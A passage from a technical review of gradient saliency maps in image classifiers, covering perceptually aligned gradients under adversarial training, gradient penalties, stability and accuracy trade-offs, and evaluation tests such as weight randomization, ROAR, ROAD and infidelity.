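In a pilot study, 11 people named the digits in attacked images. They chose the attacker's target digit as the most plausible label for 16.4 per cent of the MNIST images that fooled the penalized network, compared with 2.0 per cent for an ordinary network. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. The study was tiny, but it suggests that following a penalized network's gradient changes an image in ways people recognize.

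Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks match features that people notice. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned. The usual test is to change an image step by step along the gradient of a chosen class, with a limit on the total change that is large enough for the changes to be visible. With an ordinary network, this adds what looks like noise to the image, while with a robust network it adds features of the class.

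Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, made practical use of this test. They raised class scores with gradient steps to generate images, fill in missing regions, sharpen low-resolution pictures and turn one kind of object into another. They needed only one classifier per dataset, trained only to classify. The idea is still in use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, for example, trains a classifier adversarially so that its gradients can guide an image generator.

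Randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input, can produce this effect without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise, then altered images by following the gradient of a class logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies. The altered images resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. One synthesized solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. The method tended to produce a single object at a noise level σ of 1 and fragments scattered across the image at 0.25.

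That average gradient is SmoothGrad with n = 20, applied to a network trained with noise. The ordinary network had neither the noisy training nor the averaging, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of robustness research, cautions that claims about alignment with human perception rest mostly on visualizations, and that a proper test would need human subjects and a formal definition of alignment.

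### Training for aligned gradients

If training a network for robustness makes its gradients interpretable, training it for interpretable gradients might also make it robust, or smoothness could produce both. Two groups tested this by training networks with a penalty on gradients that pointed in the wrong direction.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to minimize

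L(x) + λ·Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))],

where g_c(x) is a target gradient for class c. The cosine ignores length, so the penalty acts on the gradient's direction and not on its size. The network never sees an altered image during training. In the simplest version, the target is r_c − x, the direction from the current image to one arbitrary training image r_c of the class. The most elaborate version takes its targets from a diffusion model, by subtracting the model's estimate of ∇log p(x) from its estimate of ∇log p(x|c).

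On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 93.6 per cent of clean images correctly and none under attack. When trained with diffusion targets, the network classified 78.6 per cent of clean images correctly, 55.4 per cent under a Euclidean attack of size 0.5, and 24.0 per cent under an attack that could change every pixel by up to 8/255. Adversarial training against the Euclidean attack gave 86.8 per cent on clean images, and 60.8 and 19.6 per cent under the two attacks. Even the single-image targets gave 46.6 per cent under the Euclidean attack. For a vision transformer, diffusion targets gave higher accuracy than adversarial training, both on clean images (85.8 against 72.8 per cent) and under the Euclidean attack (61.0 against 43.0 per cent).

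However, the targets are smooth. The vector r_c − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r_c‖², so a network that matched it exactly would compare the image's distances to ten stored pictures. The difference between any two of its logits would be a linear function of the image, so its gradient would be constant. The diffusion targets come from slightly noisy images and estimate the gradient of the best possible classifier for such images, which is also a smoothed function. These networks may therefore be robust because their gradients vary slowly, whether or not a person would recognize anything in those gradients.

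Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) come closer to separating the two with a control in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks to have small input gradients that match the direction of given maps. Some maps came from an adversarially trained network, some from an ordinary one, and some were maps of the first kind with their pixels randomly shuffled. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly.

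| Training | Clean images | Euclidean attack, size 80/255 | Attack of 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled robust maps | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary network | 84.4 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain gradients of a robust network | 85.4 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| SmoothGrad maps of a robust network | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
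| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

Against the weaker attack, shuffled maps gave nearly all of the benefit, so most of it came from the small gradient. Against the stronger attack, the pattern made a large difference. A follow-up on MNIST shuffled between 10 and 100 per cent of the pixels in each target map. Robustness fell as the shuffling increased, even though the gradients also got smaller, which should have improved robustness.

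So the pattern of the gradient seems to matter in its own right. This doesn't show that legibility matters, because the useful maps came from a robust network and may have carried information about which features that network uses. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps worked better than the same network's plain gradients, so the method does more than copy a robust network. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when the maps came from a network trained more strongly for robustness.

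### How little adversarial training is enough

Making a network's gradients legible takes much weaker adversarial training than making it robust. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with attack limits from 1/255 to 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 already had gradients that matched the objects in the images, and its clean accuracy was 90.95 per cent, compared with 90.88 for the ordinary network. Under an attack of 8/255, it classified only 4.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 47.4 per cent for the network trained at 8/255. That network's clean accuracy was lower, at 87.3 per cent.

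This fits the finding by Lunk and colleagues that even small attack limits clearly changed the gradients. *MAGIC* (2022) applies this by training a "quasi-robust" classifier against small attacks, so that the classifier can synthesize images and still classify accurately.

Even the weakest adversarial training changes a network's accuracy as well as its gradient map. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and then tested them on handwritten digits. Training with perturbations limited to 1/255 raised accuracy on the house numbers only from 94.7 to 95.4 per cent, but on the handwritten digits from 54.0 to 76.0 per cent.

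### Choosing the structure of the map

The shape of the attack limit determines which gradients training penalizes, so a designer can choose the limit to get a particular kind of map. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) did this in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* to get maps that highlight connected patches. They divided the image into patches and limited the Euclidean length of the attack within each one. For small attacks, this penalizes the sum of the gradient's Euclidean lengths in the individual patches. If the gradient's only nonzero entries are 3 and 4, the sum is √(3² + 4²) = 5 when they share a patch and 3 + 4 = 7 when they don't, so training favours gradients concentrated in a few patches.

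Another version lets the attacker change each pixel freely up to a threshold and penalizes any excess quadratically. This amounts to penalizing both the absolute and squared gradient entries, a combination statisticians call the elastic net.

The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and approaches 1 when only one entry is nonzero. On Imagenette, ordinary training gave a Gini index of 0.47. The usual per-pixel limit raised this to 0.57 at a strength of 0.01 and 0.66 at 0.10. The patch version reached at most 0.53, as one might expect when whole patches are highlighted together.

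Gong and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with different random seeds and with a tenth of the training data exchanged. Adversarial training made the two networks' maps more alike than SmoothGrad or other processing after training did, and the elastic net made them most alike. A method that deletes small entries from a SmoothGrad map also scored well on visual similarity, but its maps for the two networks highlighted different pixels and looked similar mainly because both were mostly black.

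Gong and colleagues found that adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss did not produce structured maps, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimization. By contrast, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that direct penalties gave clearer gradients than adversarial training, though they used much smaller networks and simpler images. Both comparisons rest on a few displayed maps.

Designers can even train a network so that its saliency maps better match human expectations. Gong and colleagues used records of where bird experts looked in each photograph to penalize gradients in the areas the experts ignored. The overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map rose from 33.4 to 50.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 per cent. After such training, agreement with experts is no longer independent evidence that the network has learned the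 right features.

### Stability per unit of output

In the most detailed comparison of how training affects stability, Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of a network on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's feature maps after the first layer or group of layers, mixes the blurred channels using learned weights and adds the result back to the originals. The team then compared the three versions' saliency maps on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly.

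Input-side stability was measured by adding random noise to an image without changing the prediction, then computing the structural similarity between the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and the smoothing block increased stability further, most visibly on Imagenette.

Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the logits. If φ(x) is the map and z(x) the list of logits, the score is the largest value, over nearby images x′ with the same predicted class, of

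‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c).

The division by φ(x) is entry by entry, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the map changed a lot although the logits barely changed. Adversarial training worsened this score. The figures below are for plain gradients, and integrated gradients showed the same trade-off.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
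|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity (Gini) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Output-side score (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity (Gini) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output-side score | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Sparsity (Gini) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette | Output-side score | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's explanation can fluctuate while its output hardly changes. That is a fair reading of the score, but the score doesn't show that a robust network's maps fluctuate more than an ordinary network's. It divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to keep small. Suppose a small change to the image alters an ordinary network's map by 0.4 and its logits by 0.4, while it alters a robust network's map by 0.2 and its logits by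 0.1. The robust network scores 2 and the ordinary network scores 1, even though the robust network's map changed half as much.

Two other features of the formula put robust networks at a disadvantage. First, it divides by each entry, so changes in tiny entries count as much as changes in large ones, and sparse maps consist mostly of tiny entries. Second, the score depends on the scale of the logits. Halving all the logits doubles the score without changing the predicted class or the relative changes in the map. Robust networks tend to have smaller gaps between their logits because they are less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that their confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images is 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 95 per cent or more for many ordinary networks. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability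 equally, a confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to a logit gap of 5.1, and 65 per cent to a gap of 2.8.

Much of the trade-off may therefore come from how the score is built. Seeing the score's numerator and denominator separately would help. The tests for the two kinds of stability also differ, since one adds random noise and the other looks for the worst nearby image.

The smoothing block undid about two thirds of the increase in the score on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. Some of these differences are small compared with the paper's inconsistencies. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the smoothed network scores 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, while the ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ by only 0.23.

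Replacing the Gaussian blur with a median filter gave the best plain-gradient score on Fashion-MNIST, 10.01, but the worst score for integrated gradients, 11.94. The smoothing block worked slightly better early in the network than late. The experiment didn't include an ordinary network with the block, so it can't show whether the block would help without adversarial training.

### What it costs in accuracy

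The loss of accuracy on clean images depends heavily on the attack limit and the dataset. The table gives this accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

| Source | Dataset | Limit | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
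| Ganz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6 | 82.5 |
| Ganz and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 74.4 | 52.9 |
| Gong and colleagues | Imagenette | 0.01 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| Gong and colleagues | Imagenette | 0.10 | 89.0 | 78.9 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Imagenette | 1/255 | 96.3 | 70.8 |

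The last row, from 2026, looks out of place. A limit of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 25.5 points, and the smoothing block lowered it by another 4.2, whereas Gong and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the same dataset with a larger limit. The architectures and training recipes differed, so the loss probably isn't due to robustness alone. On the other two datasets, the smoothing block slightly raised accuracy.

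In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the gradient penalty also slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, and single-step adversarial training nearly tripled it. Training with multi-step attacks takes even longer. Cresswell (2025) says in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that adversarial training also widens the differences in accuracy between classes, so accuracy can fall modestly on average but by a lot for some classes.

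Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and they prove it for one example. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other features each equal ηy, a small multiple of the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With 900 such features and η = 0.1, each is nearly useless alone, but their average has the same sign as the label 99.9 per cent of the time.

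An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 reverses this average, and accuracy falls to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. No classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy on these data can exceed 19 per cent under attack, no matter how much data it is trained on.

### A map of a different network

The example also illustrates the main objection to training for clean maps. The accurate classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 900 features and is zero on x₁, while the robust classifier's gradient is nonzero only on x₁. The robust classifier's map is much tidier, and both maps are correct, but they share no features. The tidier map therefore shows nothing about how the accurate classifier works.

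Real networks probably differ less than this, but the difference isn't negligible. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that the gradient penalty considerably reshaped the decision boundaries, which suggests that the networks make predictions for different reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues' result on handwritten digits also suggests this.

The usual reply is that people can deploy the robust network itself, so its plain gradient is the exact gradient of the network in use rather than of a smoothed version. Gong and colleagues use this argument against processing maps after training. In their example, deleting small entries from an ordinary network's map reduced its fidelity to the original gradient by more than 82 per cent, whereas adversarial training loses no fidelity because the map is still the plain gradient. That is true by definition and does not show that the plain gradient is the right answer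 to the user's question.

The strength of the reply depends on the situation. A hospital that hasn't yet chosen a classifier could train one with a small attack limit, check that it loses little accuracy, and then use both its predictions and its maps. Few hospitals would accept a loss of 10 or 20 points. A loan applicant who wants to know why last month's model refused them needs a map of that model, so retraining can't help.

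Someone who uses a network to learn about the data also has reason for caution. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the 900 weak features carry information about the label, but the robust map leaves all of them blank. A biologist using such a map to look for many small genetic effects could miss them.

A less obvious form of the problem arises when a robust network is used to help explain another network. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images, so that the edited images it offers as explanations change in ways people find meaningful. If the classifier being explained was not trained for robustness, these explanations may leave out the brittle features it depends on.

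### Data other than images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Bhusal and colleagues limit their conclusions to medium-sized image datasets and convolutional networks. Cresswell reports that in some other kinds of data, robust features don't match patterns people can perceive, and that adversarial training on such data can make behaviour harder to explain and explanations less faithful.

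Tsipras and colleagues attribute the legible gradients to the choice of attack, which plausibly explains why images are special. People don't notice small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore such changes becomes more like human vision. An equally small change to a row in a table may matter a great deal. If a bank's rule depends on whether an applicant is 17 or 18, a network trained to ignore a one-year change in age will get the rule wrong, and its map will understate the importance of age.

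For some kinds of data, a small change never gives a valid input. In the genomic networks described earlier, an attack that adds 0.03 to the entry for A produces an input that matches no real sequence, so training against it mainly controls how the network behaves between valid inputs. Replacing one base with another gives a valid input, but it may also change what the sequence does, in which case the network's output should change too.

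Aligned gradients can have a clear meaning even when human perception isn't involved. Ganz and colleagues trained two small networks on points in a plane, one of them so that its gradients pointed toward the nearest points of each class. Both classified every test point correctly. Under attack, the aligned network kept 75.5 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to zero because its decision boundary ran very close to the data. Here "aligned" means that the gradient follows the layout of the data, which researchers could check in a table or a set of molecules without judging whether a gradient map looks right.

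## Tests that remove pixels or randomize weights

Usually nobody knows which pixels a network relies on, so researchers can't check its saliency map against the right answer. Instead, they test for properties an accurate map should have. For example, the map should change when the network's weights change, and it should help predict how the output responds when part of the image is removed. Smoothed gradients do well on some of these tests and very badly on others.

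### Replacing the weights with random ones

A saliency map that stays the same after randomizing the network's weights can't describe what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* rejected Guided Backpropagation for this reason. In one example, a network trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays produced a Guided Backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from that of an untrained network with random weights.

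The plain gradient passed the weight-randomization test on an ImageNet classifier and on small networks that classify digits and clothing. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the small networks were trained on shuffled labels. These networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but they couldn't have learned what distinguishes one digit from another. Their Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit.

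SmoothGrad's maps also changed a lot under random weights, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts as a pass. But they came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure static. A calculation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests why. It uses a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In a patch of uniform colour, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are on and others off, so outlines appear in the gradient even if the filter is random. Averaging probably removes some of the static around them. A clean outline of a bird in a SmoothGrad map is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

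Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomized only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and correlated the maps from before and after. With signs included, the correlation was 0.17 for the plain gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad. With absolute values, it was 0.57 and 0.62. Smoothing therefore made the maps more responsive to the weights when the comparison kept the signs, and less responsive when it dropped them. The researchers multiplied their ImageNet maps by the image, which doesn't change with the weights, so the image probably accounts for part of the high correlations.

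### Noise also passes

A method whose maps are mostly noise will seem very responsive to the weights, because two patterns of noise don't resemble each other. Binder and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues took it up in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) says that random weights may also make the network itself less smooth, and so its gradients noisier.

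Hedström and colleagues tried two revisions. In one, they averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The maps of gradient-based methods then changed less under randomization, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap. The averaging also turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad, so this version no longer tests the plain gradient.

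The other revision measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained,

where H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. It is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. By this score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original finding. In some settings, even a map of random numbers narrowly outranked SmoothGrad.

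I would not rely much on these rankings. A histogram ignores where the values are, so shuffling all the pixels in a map leaves its score unchanged. A map that is already noisy on the trained network also cannot become much more complex after the weights are randomized.

Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all of them would pass a simple pass-or-fail test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on tasks where each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Weight randomization seems useful for rejecting methods that barely depend on the network, but not for ranking the others.

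### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. But the network may fail because it has never seen images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so lost information did not cause most of the drop.

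They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The share removed ranges from 10 to 90 per cent.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. The group trained five networks for each setting on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with a simple edge detector. In a reversed version of the test, they kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest, so higher accuracy indicated a better ranking.

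The table shows percent accuracy when a tenth of the pixels remained. Accuracy on whole images was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101. VarGrad is the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the image, and "SmoothGrad squared" squares each gradient before averaging.

| Ranking | Birdsnap: top 90% removed | Birdsnap: top 10% kept | Food-101: top 90% removed | Food-101: top 10% kept |
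|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

Removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left the photographs almost as useful for classification as whole ones. Removing pixels at random did far more damage. Hooker and colleagues concluded that plain SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient and is no better, while the squared version and VarGrad are much better than either.

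But SmoothGrad has the best score of the six in the "kept" columns, so the same ranking of pixels is the worst in one version of the test and the best in the other.

### What squaring changes

The signs of the gradient entries probably explain this contradiction. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad have positive and negative entries, and changing a pixel with a strongly negative entry affects the score as much as changing one with a strongly positive entry. Because this procedure ranks pixels from highest to lowest and removes the most negative ones last, the surviving tenth consists of influential pixels instead of unimportant ones. In the table, SmoothGrad's top and bottom tenths supported almost the same accuracy, far higher than that of a random tenth, which fits this explanation.

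Squaring a single gradient ranks the pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, which Simonyan and colleagues did for their saliency maps. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring raised the plain gradient from below the random ranking to slightly above it. They list no result for the absolute value of the SmoothGrad average, so their finding that SmoothGrad is worse than random applies only to the signed average.

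Signs can't explain the much larger gain from squaring before averaging. If g is a pixel's gradient entry at a noisy copy, then

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g.

So SmoothGrad squared is VarGrad's value plus the square of SmoothGrad's value. In the two-pixel network with σ = 0.1, this gives 6.25 + 11.8 = 18.1 for x₁ and 6.25 + 0.2 = 6.4 for x₂. Hooker and colleagues report that for many images the average gradient is much smaller than the average squared gradient. The variance then makes up most of SmoothGrad squared, which would explain why VarGrad alone does about as well.

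This result counts against the view that gradient fluctuations are meaningless. SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations away, but in this test their size identified important pixels far better than the averaged gradient did. The success of SmoothGrad squared is therefore not evidence for smoothing the gradient, because most of its map comes from the fluctuations that smoothing removes.

VarGrad can't be a general measure of importance, though. The gradient of a linear network is the same everywhere, so its VarGrad map is blank whatever the weights are. VarGrad and SmoothGrad squared may do well partly because of the shape of their maps. These two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can largely reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole object that way.

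The name "SmoothGrad squared" is also ambiguous. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) squares after averaging, which would give 11.8 and 0.2 in the two-pixel network. This would make x₁ about 60 times as important as x₂, compared with about three times in the other version, so results for one version may not hold for the other.

### Why removal tests can mislead

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it means testing a different network. Suppose a classifier uses only x₁, and x₃ is an exact copy of x₁. A correct map ranks x₁ first and gives x₃ no importance. When x₁ is removed, the retrained network uses x₃ instead and accuracy doesn't fall, which makes the correct map look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem, and they remove pixels at several levels partly for this reason. Still, their test measures how much class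 information remains in the data at least as much as it measures what the original network used.

The holes left by removed pixels can also reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of the missing pixels give a retrained network additional cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that an accurate map highlights leaves a hole where the object was, so a retrained network can infer the side from the hole's position and accuracy doesn't drop.

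They express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a new network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is how much information the remaining pixels give about the class once we know the pattern. The second term is the information the pattern gives about the class by itself. The last term can offset the second, but it is zero if the pattern is plainly visible in the image, for example when every hole has the same special colour.

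In their ROAD ("remove and debias") test, Rong and colleagues replace the removed pixels with estimates from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gaps hard to detect. They found that this let them skip the retraining, saving up to 99 per cent of the computation.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by choosing which patches to delete without regard to the image or its class. It also trains the network on images altered like the test images, then checks whether the total importance assigned to the deleted patches predicts the drop in the output. The comparison is cleaner, but an existing network would first need this training, and the scores describe only whole patches.

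### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues provide the strongest argument that averaging can make a map more faithful. Let φ(x) be the map for image x, and let I be a random change that we subtract from the image. They define

infidelity = E[(I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The product I·φ(x) is the change in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of the map's predictions. They also define

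sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for images y within a distance r of x.

Sensitivity measures how much a map changes between nearby inputs. A map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, so low sensitivity is weak evidence of a good map unless infidelity is also low.

The map with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes to the input we test. For tiny changes to single pixels, it is the plain gradient. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it is exactly the gradient of the smoothed function, because minimizing the squared error gives the same linear fit that connects SmoothGrad with LIME.

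The first image of the two-pixel network shows how much this matters. The SmoothGrad map here uses σ = 0.1.

| Standard deviation of the changes | Infidelity of the plain gradient | Infidelity of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.239 | 0.119 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000002 | 0.000012 |

SmoothGrad's squared error is half that of the plain gradient (1, 2) for the larger changes, but about 600 times as large for the smaller ones. A blank map would have a squared error of 0.240 on the larger changes, so the plain gradient is almost useless there.

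Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed map's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the original maps around x. For infidelity they prove that

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × (average infidelity of the original maps around x).

C₁ is small if the effect of a given change on the output varies little across the neighbourhood, relative to the neighbouring maps' error in predicting that effect at x. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the neighbouring maps' errors cancel. So smoothing helps when the gradient fluctuates much more than the network's response to the changes of interest. For example, if C₁ = 0.01, the bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average when C₂ is below 0.8. The theorem allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound is meaningful only when C₁ is below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

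Another of their results connects stability with faithfulness. If the changes predicted by the map vary much more between nearby images than the network's output does, the map must have high infidelity for some nearby image. Instability can therefore be a sign of unfaithfulness, though only for the kind of change that the variable I describes.

In the experiments, smoothing helped a lot on handwritten digits and much less on photographs.

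| Dataset | Sensitivity: plain | Sensitivity: SmoothGrad | Infidelity: plain | Infidelity: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests changed the images in different ways. On MNIST, they replaced the whole digit with faint noise. On the photographs, they removed square patches, and the maps were multiplied by the image. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, clearly better than SmoothGrad's, even though it had failed the weight randomization test.

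As Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose, which is the usual pattern with regularization. This is consistent with Ye and Farnia's trade-off between stability and fidelity, because they measured fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient.

Infidelity is harder to compare between networks because, like Bhusal and colleagues' output-side score, it depends on the scale of the outputs. An adversarially trained MNIST network had a gradient infidelity of 0.36, against 2.42 for an ordinary one, but some of the improvement may just reflect that robust networks respond less to changes in the image.

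### Metrics that disagree

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs with several common tests. For a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad came third on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. It came fourth when they deleted pixels in order of importance. It came last on ROAD and when they inserted pixels into an uninformative image in order of importance.

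Integrated gradients had the best score on deletion but the second-worst on ROAD. Both tests remove the highest-ranked pixels first without retraining. They differ mainly in that deletion replaces those pixels with a uniform value, while ROAD estimates their values from neighbouring pixels. I suspect that scattered holes of one colour disrupt the network's predictions, which makes a speckled map look accurate on the deletion test. ROAD's estimated values would remove this advantage.

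Another of their tests multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class score drops. The score fell by about 97 per cent with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, compared with 15 per cent with Grad-CAM. A map with only a few bright pixels turns most of the photograph black, so this test penalizes sparse maps whether or not the network relies on only a few pixels.

Rankings of networks can change as well. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much their maps changed between two stages of training, rather than under changes to the image. They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM, using 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They scored stability as the area highlighted at both stages divided by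 the area highlighted at either.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable model when measured with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable when measured with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which overstates it, because ResNet50V2 is last both times. They argue that any claim about stability should name the attribution method, and that companies should name it when they submit medical software to regulators. This seems right, and I would add the details of the score, because a method that highlights larger areas can look more stable for that reason alone. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80 per cent of an image would typically score 0.67, while two that each cover 20 per cent would score 0.11.

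Sarpong and Commey trace much of this kind of disagreement to choices that researchers often don't state, such as which reference image represents missing input. It could be black, the average image, a blurred copy or a random training image. If the reference is black, replacing a black cat's pixels with it changes nothing, however much the network relies on them. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct without first stating these choices.

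### What a pass establishes

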